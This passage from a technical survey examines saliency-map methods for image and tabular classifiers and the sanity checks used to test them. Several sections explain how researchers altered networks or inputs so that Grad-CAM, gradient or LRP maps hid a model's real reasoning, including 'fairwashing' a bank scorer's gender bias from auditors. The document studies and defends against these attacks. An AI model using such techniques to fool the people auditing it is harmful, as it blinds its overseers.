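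They also applied the manipulation to DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50, which Heo and colleagues had used too, and to Inception-v3 and ConvNeXt-Tiny. They fine-tuned each network for one pass through the training data, with a target that was bright along the border. With map values scaled from 0 to 1, the average squared difference between the old and new Grad-CAM maps for 5,000 ImageNet pictures ranged from 0.10 for DenseNet-121 to 0.25 for Inception-v3. A value of 0.25 means that the map typically changed by half the scale at each position.

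The team also trained networks to distinguish real irises from printouts, patterned contact lenses and other kinds of eye image. Networks trained towards the false target, the border pattern, were no less accurate (97.7% on average) than networks trained towards regions that people had marked as relevant (97.2%). *Divisive Decisions* (2025) applied passive fooling to tasks with only two classes, including chest X-rays. In the examples it shows, the fooling worked on most of the networks, but only partly on one that detects fake irises.

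### Whether the network's reasoning had changed

The example of the two equal pixels raises a problem for the demonstration. The network with the score $2x_1$ ignores the second pixel, so a map that gives that pixel no importance is correct. Similarly, fine-tuning might have changed what the network relies on, and the new maps might accurately describe the changed network.

This matters most for the regulator's problem, which Heo and colleagues also tested in practice. They trained a classifier with eight convolutional layers on Adult, a public dataset for predicting people's incomes. LRP gave high importance to race and sex. They then applied location fooling, with a target of 0 for those two features. The altered classifier was essentially as accurate as before, but the LRP scores no longer revealed the bias. Another reviewer of their paper asked whether a developer who ended up with sensible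 explanations might in fact have fixed the model.

Heo and colleagues tested whether top-k fooling aimed at Grad-CAM had changed a network's reasoning, using a DenseNet121 before and after the fooling and 10,000 validation images. They disturbed the pixels of each image step by step, starting with those a map ranked as most important, and measured the effect on the prediction. If the map is right about what the network uses, the prediction should quickly get worse. They tested both networks with three rankings, taken from the original network's map, the altered network's map and a random order.

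When Heo and colleagues followed the order given by the original map, the two networks' performance dropped almost identically, which suggests that the altered network still relied on the same parts of the picture as before. When they followed the altered network's map, both networks' performance dropped less than with a random order. The new map therefore highlighted parts that mattered less to the altered network than randomly chosen parts, and they conclude that it is a wrong interpretation.

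This is good evidence that the reasoning of the tested network stayed the same. Top-k fooling penalises importance on the pixels that the original map ranked highest, so if the reasoning had not changed, the new map should be worse than a random order at identifying the pixels the network relies on, and it was. Removing pixels is an imperfect test, but both networks were tested the same way, and their close agreement is hard to explain if they relied on different things.

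However, the check covers only one network and one kind of fooling. It does not cover the income classifier, so fine-tuning may have reduced that classifier's reliance on race and sex as well as hiding it. The reviewer who criticised the success rate was not convinced by the check, and suggested that the prediction might need only a very small amount of importance left on the relevant parts. In that case the new map would greatly distort the relative importance of the parts but would not be completely wrong.

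### A network with exactly the same predictions

Viering and colleagues avoided this problem by building a network whose scores are the same as the original's for every possible picture, apart from rounding. They started from VGG-16 and added one more filter to the last convolutional layer. Every weight in the filter is zero, and its constant term is 100, so its feature map contains the value 100 at every position whatever the picture shows. The next layer multiplies each of these entries by 100 and adds them to its sums. To cancel this, Viering and colleagues subtracted the same total from the layer's own constant term. If the new map contributes $N$ entries, each sum becomes

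$$r_{\text{new}} = r_{\text{old}} + 100 \times 100 \times N - 100 \times 100 \times N = r_{\text{old}}$$

and everything after that layer is unchanged.

The same change works on the two-pixel network from earlier. Its single feature map is $(3, 0)$, its score is the sum of the entries, and Grad-CAM correctly returns $(3, 0)$. Now add a second feature map, $(100, 100)$, which is the same for every picture, give each of its entries a weight of 100 and add a constant of −20,000 to the score. The new score is

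$$3 + 0 + 100 \times 100 + 100 \times 100 - 20{,}000 = 3$$

which is the same as before. The average gradient is still 1 for the old map, and it is 100 for the new one, because raising either new entry by 1 would raise the score by 100. The heatmap is therefore

$$1 \times (3, 0) + 100 \times (100, 100) = (10003, 10000)$$

Software usually divides a heatmap by its largest value before displaying it, which gives about $(1, 0.9997)$. The two pixels look equally important, although the left one still produces the whole score. The same happens with any other picture, because an original feature map of $(a, b)$ still gives a score of $a + b$, but the heatmap becomes $(a + 10000, b + 10000)$.

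Grad-CAM fails here because it multiplies a feature map's full value by its gradient. The gradient of 100 correctly describes how the score would change if the new entries rose, but they can't rise, because the new filter ignores the picture. The constant of −20,000 cancels the new map's effect on the score, but it isn't part of any feature map, so Grad-CAM leaves it out. The network still computes the same function of the pixels, so the gradient with respect to the pixels doesn't change, and a plain gradient map or an integrated gradients map would look the same as before.

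VGG-16's accuracy on the ImageNet validation set was 0.71592 before the change and 0.71594 after. Viering and colleagues traced the difference to rounding in their software's low-precision numbers. Grad-CAM's maps for the altered network were almost perfectly flat. With a small change to the architecture, the team could also replace the flat map with any fixed image, and they chose a smiley face.

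A user who saw the same heatmap for every picture would soon become suspicious, so Viering and colleagues built two more versions whose false maps depend on the input. In one, the maps vary from picture to picture in a random-looking way. The other gives the original maps unless the picture contains a particular sticker, in which case Grad-CAM highlights the sticker, even though the sticker has nothing to do with the predicted class. Testing this second network on pictures without the sticker would not reveal the manipulation.

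Viering and colleagues acknowledge that someone who inspects the architecture or the code could find the added parts. They expected that an attacker could do something similar without changing the architecture, because large networks have many weights they don't need. Heo and colleagues did this by fine-tuning, but they could not guarantee that the predictions would stay the same. In the two-pixel network and the altered VGG-16, the added terms always cancel, so the reasoning did not change along with the map.

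### Misleading maps without an attack

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau found in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024) that Grad-CAM can also mislead when nobody has tried to fool it. It fails because it averages the gradients over each feature map.

Suppose the two-pixel network has the feature map $(3, 2)$, and its score uses only the left entry. The gradients are $(1, 0)$, and their average is ½. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole map by ½ and returns $(1.5, 1)$, so the right pixel gets two thirds as much importance as the left, although the network ignores it.

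To see whether this happens in a realistic network, Taimeskhanov and colleagues modified a VGG-16 so that it could not use the bottom of the picture, and trained it on ImageNet. They fixed at zero the weights that read the lowest nine of the fourteen rows in the last feature maps. The top five rows still respond to pixels some way below them, so the network lost access to only the bottom 54 of the picture's 224 rows of pixels, or 24% of its area. It still reached a top-1 accuracy of 66.5%, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the restriction.

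They then tested Grad-CAM on 100 composite pictures with one animal at the top and another of the same class in the part the network could not see. They divided the size of the map in the unseen part by the size of the whole map, where size means the square root of the sum of the squared scores. A correct map would score 0%, but Grad-CAM averaged 22.7% on these pictures and 21.6% on another 100 made by an image generator. An evenly bright map would score 49%, so Grad-CAM gave more weight to the part the network could see, but it still marked some of the unseen animals as important.

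Engineers rarely block a quarter of the picture as the restricted network does, so the experiment doesn't show how often Grad-CAM makes this mistake on networks in normal use. But Taimeskhanov and colleagues did not design the restriction to mislead any interpretation method, and they proved that in a simpler network with enough filters, the effect can be expected even with random weights. HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies each entry of a feature map by its own gradient instead of the average gradient, scored 0 on both sets of pictures. In the two-pixel example, it correctly returns $(3 \times 1, 2 \times 0) = (3, 0)$.

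## Whether manipulability counts against a method

Heo and colleagues argue that an interpretation method should have to withstand model manipulation as well as pass the randomisation tests. Viering and colleagues similarly present their altered network as "another sanity check" that Grad-CAM fails. How much such a failure matters depends on what the alteration changed and who will use the method.

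### Two demands on a saliency map

A saliency map should change if and only if the model's computation changes. The randomisation tests check only whether the map changes when the computation changes drastically. Manipulation experiments are mostly about whether the map stays the same when the computation does.

The two demands are compatible, because one requires a map to change when the weights are randomised, and the other requires it to stay the same when the network is altered but still computes the same function. The plain gradient meets both. It changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights, and it depends only on the function the network computes. Grad-CAM meets only the first demand. An edge detector meets only the second, because it doesn't use the model.

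Guided backpropagation meets neither condition. Networks with the scores $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(5x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ compute the same function, since both give $3x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. At $x = 1$ the gradient is 3 for both. Guided backpropagation returns 3 for the first network but 5 for the second, because it discards the negative gradient passed back to $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$.

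The demands would conflict if the second one covered all equally accurate models. Suppose two features are closely correlated, such as income and tax paid, and two equally accurate models each rely on a different one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that in such cases no ranking of features can be faithful to each model, the same for all of them, and complete. Faithful rankings would differ between the two models, and calling the features tied would leave the ranking incomplete. A map that changes between two equally accurate models may therefore be correct for both.

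### When the function stays the same

Sundararajan and colleagues call the second demand implementation invariance: two networks that give equal outputs for all inputs must receive identical maps. They argue that a network often has more weights than it needs, so training can reach different weights for the same function, depending on the random starting point. An explanation should not depend on which of these weights training happens to reach.

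Gradients satisfy the requirement because the chain rule guarantees the same result however a function is divided into layers. Integrated gradients averages gradients, so it satisfies the requirement too. LRP fails because it replaces gradients with larger steps, for which the chain rule does not generally hold. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad and SHAP among the methods that satisfy the requirement. SHAP scores a feature by its average effect on the output when it is added to different sets of other features.

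Viering and colleagues altered VGG-16 so that it computes the same function as the original but Grad-CAM produces a flat heatmap for it. This shows that Grad-CAM violates implementation invariance. If the map is supposed to explain the function, at least one of the two maps must be wrong, and the flaw is in Grad-CAM.

Someone who wants an account of the model's internal steps could reject the requirement, but that wouldn't justify Grad-CAM's result here. The added filter's contribution always cancels out, so it cannot be part of why the model labels one picture "goldfish" and another "fire engine".

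### When the function changes away from the data

Heo and colleagues' fine-tuning differs because it changes the function the network computes. The fine-tuned network gives nearly the same predictions as the original on realistic pictures, but it may behave differently on inputs that nobody would give it. Implementation invariance therefore doesn't apply to the two networks, and an attacker can manipulate the explanations produced even by methods that satisfy it.

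Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, illustrate this with a bank that scores loan applicants by gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income:

$$\text{score} = 0.9 \times \text{gender} + 0.1 \times \text{income}$$

The gradient for gender and income is $(0.9, 0.1)$, which exposes the discrimination. The bank then adds the applicant's tax as a third feature. Everyone pays 40% of their income in tax, so $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{tax}$ is zero for every applicant, and the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity without changing anyone's score. The gradient for gender, income and tax is now $(0.9, 400.1, -1000)$, so gender looks negligible.

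For a man whose income is 1 in the bank's units, gradient times input gives 0.9, 400.1 and −400. These add up to his score of 1, so checking the total would not reveal the trick.

The new gradient is correct for the altered function. If an applicant's tax rose by 0.001 while their income stayed the same, the score would fall by 1. But this can't happen under the bank's tax rule, so the gradient mostly describes applicants who don't exist and is misleading about how the bank treats its customers.

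Image classifiers leave far more room for this. A picture with $D$ pixel values can change in $D$ independent directions, but researchers generally expect realistic pictures to vary in far fewer, $d$. Training fixes the scores only for realistic pictures, so the gradient in the other $D - d$ directions can change without affecting those scores. Anders and colleagues proved that for any classifier and any target map, another classifier exists that gives the same outputs on all the data and has a gradient map close to the target. If the maps are scaled so that no pixel can be off by more than 1, the average squared error is at most $d/D$. If realistic pictures varied in 50 of 1,000 directions, the error would be at most 0.05.

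The theorem shows that such a function exists, but not that training can find it. Anders and colleagues therefore fine-tuned networks on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) to produce maps that matched a target in the shape of the number 42. The structural similarity between the new maps and the target was about 0.8, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%. A single altered network produced misleading maps for the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

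The same freedom affects networks that nobody has attacked. Ordinary training doesn't determine the gradient in unrealistic directions either, so its components in those directions are essentially random. Anders and colleagues think this is one reason gradient maps look noisy.

### When the gradient changes between nearly identical pictures

A correct gradient can also mislead because it describes the function only at one point. For example, a network with the score $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ returns the larger of its two inputs. Its gradient is $(1, 0)$ at $(1.001, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$ at $(1, 1.001)$. The two points are almost the same and both score 1.001, but the first map highlights only $x_1$ and the second only $x_2$.

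In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) manipulated maps by changing the input picture rather than the network. For each of six interpretation methods, they took 100 random ImageNet pictures and adjusted the pixels slightly until the method's map matched that of an unrelated picture, so a photograph of a dog could receive the map of a cat. The network, VGG-16, still classified the pictures the same way, and its outputs barely changed.

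They trace the problem to curvature. All the pictures with a given score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short move along it turns the gradient a long way. For two nearby pictures $p$ and $p_0$ with the same score, and gradients $h$ scaled to length 1, they proved that

$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, p_0) \le \beta C\, d(p, p_0)$$

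Here $d$ is the distance between the pictures along the surface, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature nearby, and $C$ depends on the weights. The bound applies to networks with softplus, a rounded version of ReLU, and $\beta$ sets how sharp the corner is. As $\beta$ grows, softplus approaches ReLU and the bound becomes useless.

More recent attacks need less access to the model. In *EXIAA*, Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) used only a model's predictions and explanations. They found a photograph of the second most likely class, took the pixels its explanation map marked as most important, and blended them faintly into the original picture. This changed the maps of two ImageNet networks more than random noise of the same strength did. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* extends targeted attacks to CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text.

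### Whether hostile models are a fair test

Viering and colleagues grant that Grad-CAM was not designed for deliberately manipulated models, but argue that their altered networks are still valid and accurate, so a valid explanation of them should exist.

For an engineer debugging her own network, a successful attack is by itself only weak evidence against a method, because ordinary training doesn't reward false heatmaps. She needs to know whether the same weakness can appear by accident. Training is unlikely to produce a filter with a large constant output that the next layer exactly cancels. But gradients in unrealistic directions are undetermined in any network, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that Grad-CAM's averaging can mislead without an attack. Viering and colleagues want researchers to work out which assumptions Grad-CAM relies on, so that users can check them.

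An outside auditor cannot ignore manipulated models, because she doesn't know whether she has one. An engineer may not know either if she downloaded her network or paid a cloud company to train it, because, as Viering and colleagues point out, someone could have tampered with it before she received it.

If a dishonest developer can produce an innocent-looking map as easily as an honest developer can, an auditor learns almost nothing from it. A map that shows race as important is still worth investigating, because the developer has no reason to fake it. Manipulability therefore mainly undermines the use of explanations to clear a model.

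Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, call methods that explain a finished model "structurally incapable" of certifying that the model's reasoning is fair. That seems right for an auditor who has only the explanations, but one who can also run her own tests on the model can better judge whether its reasoning is fair.

If trust means usefulness for a stated task, manipulability matters when someone gains from misleading the user. Selvaraju and colleagues could use Grad-CAM to find gender bias in their own classifier because nobody was trying to hide the bias, and they could test the diagnosis by retraining the classifier.

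### Measuring resistance to manipulation

It would be useful to measure how far an attacker can change a method's maps for a given loss of accuracy. When Heo and colleagues used location fooling against Grad-CAM on VGG19, top-5 accuracy fell only from 90.9% to 90.4%. When they tried to fool SmoothGrad on the same network, top-5 accuracy fell by around 10% before the maps looked convincingly false. A user would probably notice a loss that large, so SmoothGrad did much better in this comparison.

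Such a figure describes only the best attack anyone has tried. The penalty in the SmoothGrad experiment used plain gradient maps, so an attack aimed at SmoothGrad might reduce accuracy less. A single ratio also doesn't work for Viering and colleagues' network, which in theory loses no accuracy. Reporting the largest change achieved at several levels of lost accuracy, including zero, would be more informative.

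Requiring the attacker to preserve accuracy also leaves room to change the model's predictions, because two equally accurate models can make different mistakes. *Unifying VXAI*, which lists resistance to manipulation as a measure called "adversarial model resilience", describes a stricter version that limits the change in the prediction scores. A tester should still check that the model relies on the same features as before, or a method could be penalised for correctly describing a changed model. An edge detector would get a perfect score on this measure, so a good score means little unless the method also passes the randomisation tests.

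### Defences and what they cost

Smoothing the network is the defence that takes the least computation. Dombrowski and colleagues compute the map from a copy of the network in which softplus with a small $\beta$ replaces every ReLU. In the example of the larger of two inputs, with $\beta = 1$, both maps become about $(0.5, 0.5)$. Computing a softplus map takes one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy of the input, typically 10 to 50. Both methods were much harder to manipulate than the unsmoothed ones, even when the attacker targeted the smoothed maps directly. The softplus map loses some faithfulness, because it describes a smoother network than the one making the predictions.

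Smoothing does not help the bank's customers. The altered score is linear, so its gradient is $(0.9, 400.1, -1000)$ everywhere, and averaging the gradient over noisy copies of an applicant gives the same three numbers.

Anders and colleagues defend against manipulation by removing the part of the gradient that points away from realistic data. This keeps only the directions in which the data varies, known as the tangent space. In the bank example, the result is about $(0.9, 0.086, 0.034)$ for both the original and the altered model, with gender again the largest. These directions can be hard to find. For MNIST and Fashion MNIST, the team fitted a flat surface through each picture's nearest neighbours. CIFAR-10 has too few similar pictures for this, so they trained a separate network to learn the directions, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They describe ImageNet as expensive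 and challenging. An auditor would also need representative data, which the developer may not provide.

Another defence is to combine several interpretation methods, in the hope that an attacker cannot fool them all. This works poorly if the methods share a weakness. Anders and colleagues, for example, fooled three gradient-based methods with one network.

*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) combines SHAP with LIME, which makes many altered copies of an input and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. The copies are often unrealistic, and an attack by Slack and colleagues exploits this. The attacker's model discriminates on real people's data but follows a harmless rule on inputs it detects as altered copies. LIME fails abruptly once the model detects the copies well, while SHAP starts to fail when detection is weaker, but more gradually. Multiplying the two methods' scores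 exposed the bias over a wider range of detector performance. However, Chauhan and colleagues used detectors built for LIME's or SHAP's copies separately, not one built for the combination, as a determined attacker would use. They also did not test whether the combined scores explain ordinary models well.

*Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) offers a guarantee that holds however clever the attacker is. The method allows each weight to vary by up to a fixed percentage and calculates a range that must contain every gradient the network could then have. For example, if a network multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, its gradient is 6. If each weight may vary by 10%, the gradient must lie between $1.8 \times 2.7 = 4.86$ and $2.2 \times 3.3 = 7.26$. If no gradient in the range is close to the attacker's target, no attack within these limits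 can succeed.

The calculation takes about as much compute as four forward passes, but the range widens with every layer. In a chain of ten such multiplications, it would run from 35% to 259% of the original gradient. Wicker and colleagues therefore trained networks to keep the range narrow and obtained guarantees on six datasets, from financial records to medical images. Taken to the extreme, this training produces a linear classifier, so narrowing the range makes the network less flexible. The guarantee covers only small changes to the weights, so it doesn't help an auditor who can't tell how much a developer changed them. It also doesn't cover an added filter.

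### A limit that needs no attacker

Resisting manipulation is of little use if the user could not have answered their question from the original map. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two popular methods, integrated gradients and SHAP, are not guaranteed to answer simple questions about a model, such as whether slightly raising an applicant's credit score would raise the output.

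The theorem covers any method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

Consider a rule that looks at a feature's score and answers "rising" or "falling". Let its specificity be its lowest chance of being right on any rising model, and its sensitivity its lowest chance of being right on any falling model. Then

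$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives ½ for both, so no rule can guarantee a better trade-off than guessing.

Integrated gradients can give the same score whether a model's output is rising or falling at the input. For a model $F$ with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the score must be $F(1) - F(0)$. If $F(x) = x$, the score is 1 and the output is rising at the input. If $F$ climbs from 0 to 2 at $x = 0.5$ and then falls in a straight line to 1 at $x = 1$, the score is also 1, but the output is falling at the input.

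The proof assumes that the baseline includes values outside the small range the question is about, and that the set of possible models includes functions that behave differently near the input than further away. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models don't, and integrated gradients gives the right answer for them. The theorem does not apply to Grad-CAM, which is not complete, or to the plain gradient, which gives the right answer for small enough changes.

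The theorem is about the worst case, so the troublesome models could be rare in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. However, the image experiments tested the methods on single pixels, and people usually read a heatmap by region, so these results are weaker evidence about whether a heatmap can pick out the right part of a picture.

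Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then testing it directly, by changing the feature and running the model again. In one of their examples, testing whether a fairly smooth model reacts to any of ten pixels takes roughly 20,000 runs to reach a detection rate above 90%.

The bank's auditor would need far fewer. If she changes an applicant's gender and keeps income and tax the same, the score changes by 1.8 in both the original and the altered model. Both versions of the applicant are realistic, so the bank cannot hide the difference without changing how it scores real people. The test is weaker when a feature cannot realistically change alone. Changing someone's race but not their neighbourhood or school may produce an unlikely applicant, and a model like the one in Slack and colleagues' attack could detect such applicants and score them without bias.

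## When uninformative maps pass and informative maps fail

Heo and colleagues proposed adding resistance to manipulation to the randomisation tests. Their proposal relies on those tests already rejecting the right methods, but a test can safely reject methods only if sound methods always pass it. Several teams have since found reasons why a sound method might fail the parameter randomisation test and why a useless one might do well on it.

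### Noise gets a nearly perfect score

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) examined the formula for SSIM, one of the measures that Adebayo and colleagues used to compare maps. For two windows $A$ and $B$ at the same place in two maps, SSIM is

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{c_1 + 2\,m_A m_B}{c_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2} \times \frac{c_2 + 2\,\mathrm{cov}_{AB}}{c_2 + v_A + v_B}$$

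The first factor compares the average values $m_A$ and $m_B$. The second compares the patterns, using the variances $v_A$ and $v_B$ and the covariance $\mathrm{cov}_{AB}$. The covariance is positive when the windows tend to be bright in the same places and zero when they are unrelated. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small. Two identical windows score 1.

Now suppose that both maps consist of independent random values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their averages are equal, so the first factor is 1. Their covariance is 0, and each has a variance of 1/12, or about 0.0833. With the customary value of 0.0009 for $c_2$, the SSIM is

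$$\frac{0.0009}{0.0833 + 0.0833 + 0.0009} \approx 0.005$$

In the parameter test, low similarity counts in a method's favour, so a method that returned random noise regardless of the picture or the network would get a nearly perfect score. Binder and colleagues proved that, for maps with given averages and variances, SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero, provided the covariance cannot be negative. They proved similar results for rank correlation and the average squared difference between maps.

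Noise also helps a method pass when its maps contain structure, such as edges. An edge detector returns the same map before and after randomisation, so the SSIM between the two maps is 1. Suppose we add fresh random noise to each map, with three times the variance of the edge map. If the edge map's variance is 1, each noisy map has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 1. Ignoring the small constants, the SSIM falls to $2 \times 1 / (4 + 4) = 0.25$. The edge detector now seems to respond strongly to the weights, although it still doesn't use them.

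This matters for real methods because gradients in ReLU networks behave much like noise. Binder and colleagues also measured the squared difference between maps, scaled so that unrelated maps with averages near zero would score 2. They found that the gradient and integrated gradients scored close to 2, and took this as a possible sign of noise.

The gradient's noise comes from the weights, since the same network and picture always give the same gradient, so the gradient does depend on the model. But the similarity score cannot separate this noise from changes that reflect what the network has lost. A lower similarity for the gradient than for LRP is therefore not evidence that the gradient describes the network better.

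### Why a faithful map should stay partly the same

Cascading randomisation starts at the top of the network, so the lower layers keep their trained weights until late in the test. Binder and colleagues write the half-randomised network as

$$f(x, \theta_R) = g(\phi(x), \theta_R)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the lower layers, which are still trained, and $g$ for the upper layers, whose weights $\theta_R$ are random. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, nothing built on top of it can respond to that pixel either. A correct map should give the pixel a score near zero both before and after randomisation, and this makes the two maps similar.

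The two-pixel network from earlier sections has the feature map $(3, 0)$ and a top weight of 1, so the correct map is $(3, 0)$. If randomisation changes the top weight to 0.5, the score becomes 1.5 and the correct map becomes $(1.5, 0)$. The rank correlation between the two maps is 1, the worst possible result on the test, although both maps are correct. With this random weight, a method could do better only by giving an incorrect map.

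Binder and colleagues saw the same effect in VGG-16. They kept the layers up to the twelfth, randomised the rest with five random seeds, and compared LRP maps. The outline of a fish, a person's fingers and a golf flagstick stood out before and after randomisation, while the surface of a lake and the grass had little importance in either case. The lake and the grass already had little importance in a map of the twelfth layer's output, which is computed before any of the randomised layers.

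Strong signals also tend to stay strong. Suppose a unit receives $n_L$ large inputs and $n_S$ small ones, where every large input is at least $K$ times every small one, and its weights are random with an average of zero. If the large inputs together push the unit up, the probability that the small inputs together push it up at least as much is at most

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{\sqrt{n_S/n_L}}{K}\right)$$

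For equal numbers of large and small inputs and $K = 10$, this is about 3%. If there are a hundred times as many small inputs as large ones, it is 25%. The theorem covers only a single unit, but Binder and colleagues estimated the probabilities from the activations of three trained networks and found them small. The parts of a picture that strongly activate the lower layers will therefore usually dominate the map, regardless of the random weights in the layers above.

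Many networks also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. If a tester randomises the layer, the copied signal survives. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes still correlated with the original scores. After they randomised a layer near the top, the LRP map looked almost the same as before. The part of the map that came through the skip connection hardly changed, and the part that came through the random weights changed a lot but was too weak to affect the overall map much.

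This last argument applies mainly to the independent form of the test, which randomises one layer at a time. Cascading randomisation starts with the layer that produces the class scores, which ruins the predictions immediately, so unchanged predictions can't justify an unchanged map. The other two arguments still apply, because they concern the input that upper layers receive from lower ones.

### The disagreement with occlusion

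Binder and colleagues tried to explain why two kinds of test disagree. They used the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set and three networks, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. For each map, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring image patches one after another with blurred copies and measured how far the predicted probability fell. The probability fell much further with guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP than with the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. The order was reversed on the parameter test.

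They give more weight to the occlusion test because it examines the trained network that people will use rather than a half-random one. Most of the team had helped introduce LRP, so they had some stake in the outcome. Their claim that informative methods fail depends on which test is right, though their proof about noise does not.

Guided backpropagation may also have done well in the occlusion experiment because it marks edges, and blurring removes the most from patches with sharp edges. It could therefore do well even if its maps contained little information about the network. An edge detector would have been a useful comparison, but the experiment didn't include one.

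### How the task changes the verdict

An informative method can also fail a sanity check because of the pictures the tester chooses. An MNIST picture shows one digit on a black background. A correct map for a trained network would highlight the digit, since the network has nothing else to use, and a map for a random network might reasonably do the same. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the similarity of the two maps then isn't evidence for or against the method. The paper suggests the same may be true of ImageNet, where the labelled object is often alone and near the middle.

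They treat this as a problem of confounding. The task determines both which pictures the tester uses and what the trained network has learned, so it can distort the comparison between trained and random networks. They propose averaging the difference between the maps over all the tasks $t$ that picture $x$ could have come from:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

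$S(x; M_t)$ is the map for a network trained on task $t$, and $S(x; M')$ is the map for a random network. The original test is the special case with only natural tasks, such as naming the digit.

Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks for which they knew what a correct map would show. In the first, they deleted the bottom half of 50% of the MNIST pictures and trained a network to detect the deletion. For an intact digit, this network's guided backpropagation map differed clearly from a random network's. In the second, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit and trained one network to classify the addition and another to classify the digit. Both networks reached 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient each highlighted the object that each network needed.

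The most convincing task used pairs of small ImageNet pictures, one from a group of five classes that included espresso and the other from a group that included baboon. The correct label was always the class of the picture from the first group. A ResNet18 fine-tuned on this task reached about 77% accuracy. Given an espresso and a baboon, guided backpropagation on the fine-tuned network highlighted only the espresso. On a random network, and on an ImageNet network that had not learned the task, it highlighted both pictures. A baboon has plenty of edges too, so guided backpropagation must be doing more than drawing edges here.

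The evidence consists of example maps, not similarity scores. The revised test is also easy to pass, because a method only has to respond on some of the tasks. Yona and Greenfeld accept this, and suspect that the test is too weak to distinguish between existing methods. Both methods pass, so the test gives no reason to prefer either.

### Signs, inputs and text

Whether integrated gradients passes a sanity check can depend on whether the tester keeps the signs of the scores. The rank correlation with the original map fell to 0 when Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, but levelled off at about 0.4 when they dropped the signs and left out the black pixels. They traced the remaining correlation to the last step of integrated gradients, which multiplies the average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline. Multiplying the same digits by unrelated random vectors gave nearly the same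 average correlation, 0.424.

On this measure, integrated gradients would score about 0.4 even if randomisation removed everything the network contributed to the map. A tester who expected a correlation of 0 would wrongly conclude that the method was ignoring some of the weights.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested integrated gradients with and without multiplying by the input. For images, they randomised an Inception network from the top down. Without the multiplication, the maps looked random from the third step, and their SSIM with the original map was almost half as high as with it. They recommend comparing both versions to see how much of a map comes from the input.

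For text, they used BERT, a language model fine-tuned to tell positive sentences from negative ones. When they randomised its weights, the maps from both versions of integrated gradients changed markedly, with a typical cosine similarity close to 0, the value for unrelated maps. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and integrated gradients scores each number separately. The researchers add these scores to get one per word, and the positive and negative ones largely cancel. Words also have no equivalent of the black pixels, which score zero for every network.

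Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to randomisation for text than for pictures, but they used SSIM for pictures and cosine similarity for text. When they used rank correlation for pictures, it also fell close to zero after the first step, with or without the multiplication. Much of the apparent difference between pictures and text may therefore come from the measure.

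### Making a failing method pass

If a method fails the sanity checks, its designer can change it until it passes. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, did this for gradient times input by comparing each pixel's scores across classes. Their method computes a map for every class. In the predicted class's map, it keeps a positive score only if no other class gives that pixel a higher score, and a negative score only if no other class gives it a lower one. It sets all other scores to zero.

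Many pixels score positively in the maps for several classes at once. A pixel that adds 2 to the score for "husky" and 3 to the score for "wolf" isn't a good reason to choose husky over wolf.

In a random network with $k$ classes, each class is equally likely to give a pixel the highest score, so competition should set a pixel in the chosen class's map to zero with probability $1 - 1/k$. For the 1,000 ImageNet classes, that is about 99.9% of the pixels. When Gupta and Arora randomised only the top layer of VGG-19, the map of a bird made with competition was almost blank, while gradient times input still showed the bird after they randomised several blocks. Competition also removed much of the bird from LRP maps on VGG-16. In the label test, it removed the shape of the digit from the map for a network trained on random MNIST labels.

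In a trained network the map doesn't go blank, because the predicted class usually scores much higher than the others, often two to four times as high. The pixels' scores add up at least roughly to the class score, so the predicted class tends to win more pixels than it would by chance.

Competition between classes makes a method's existing sensitivity to randomisation easier to see. Gradient times input already changed under randomisation, but mostly in its signs, which are easy to miss in a picture. Competition turns those changes into visible blank areas, so a user is less likely to mistake a random network's map for a trained one's. It would not make an edge detector sensitive, because an edge detector would give every class the same map, all the classes would tie, and the map would stay as it was.

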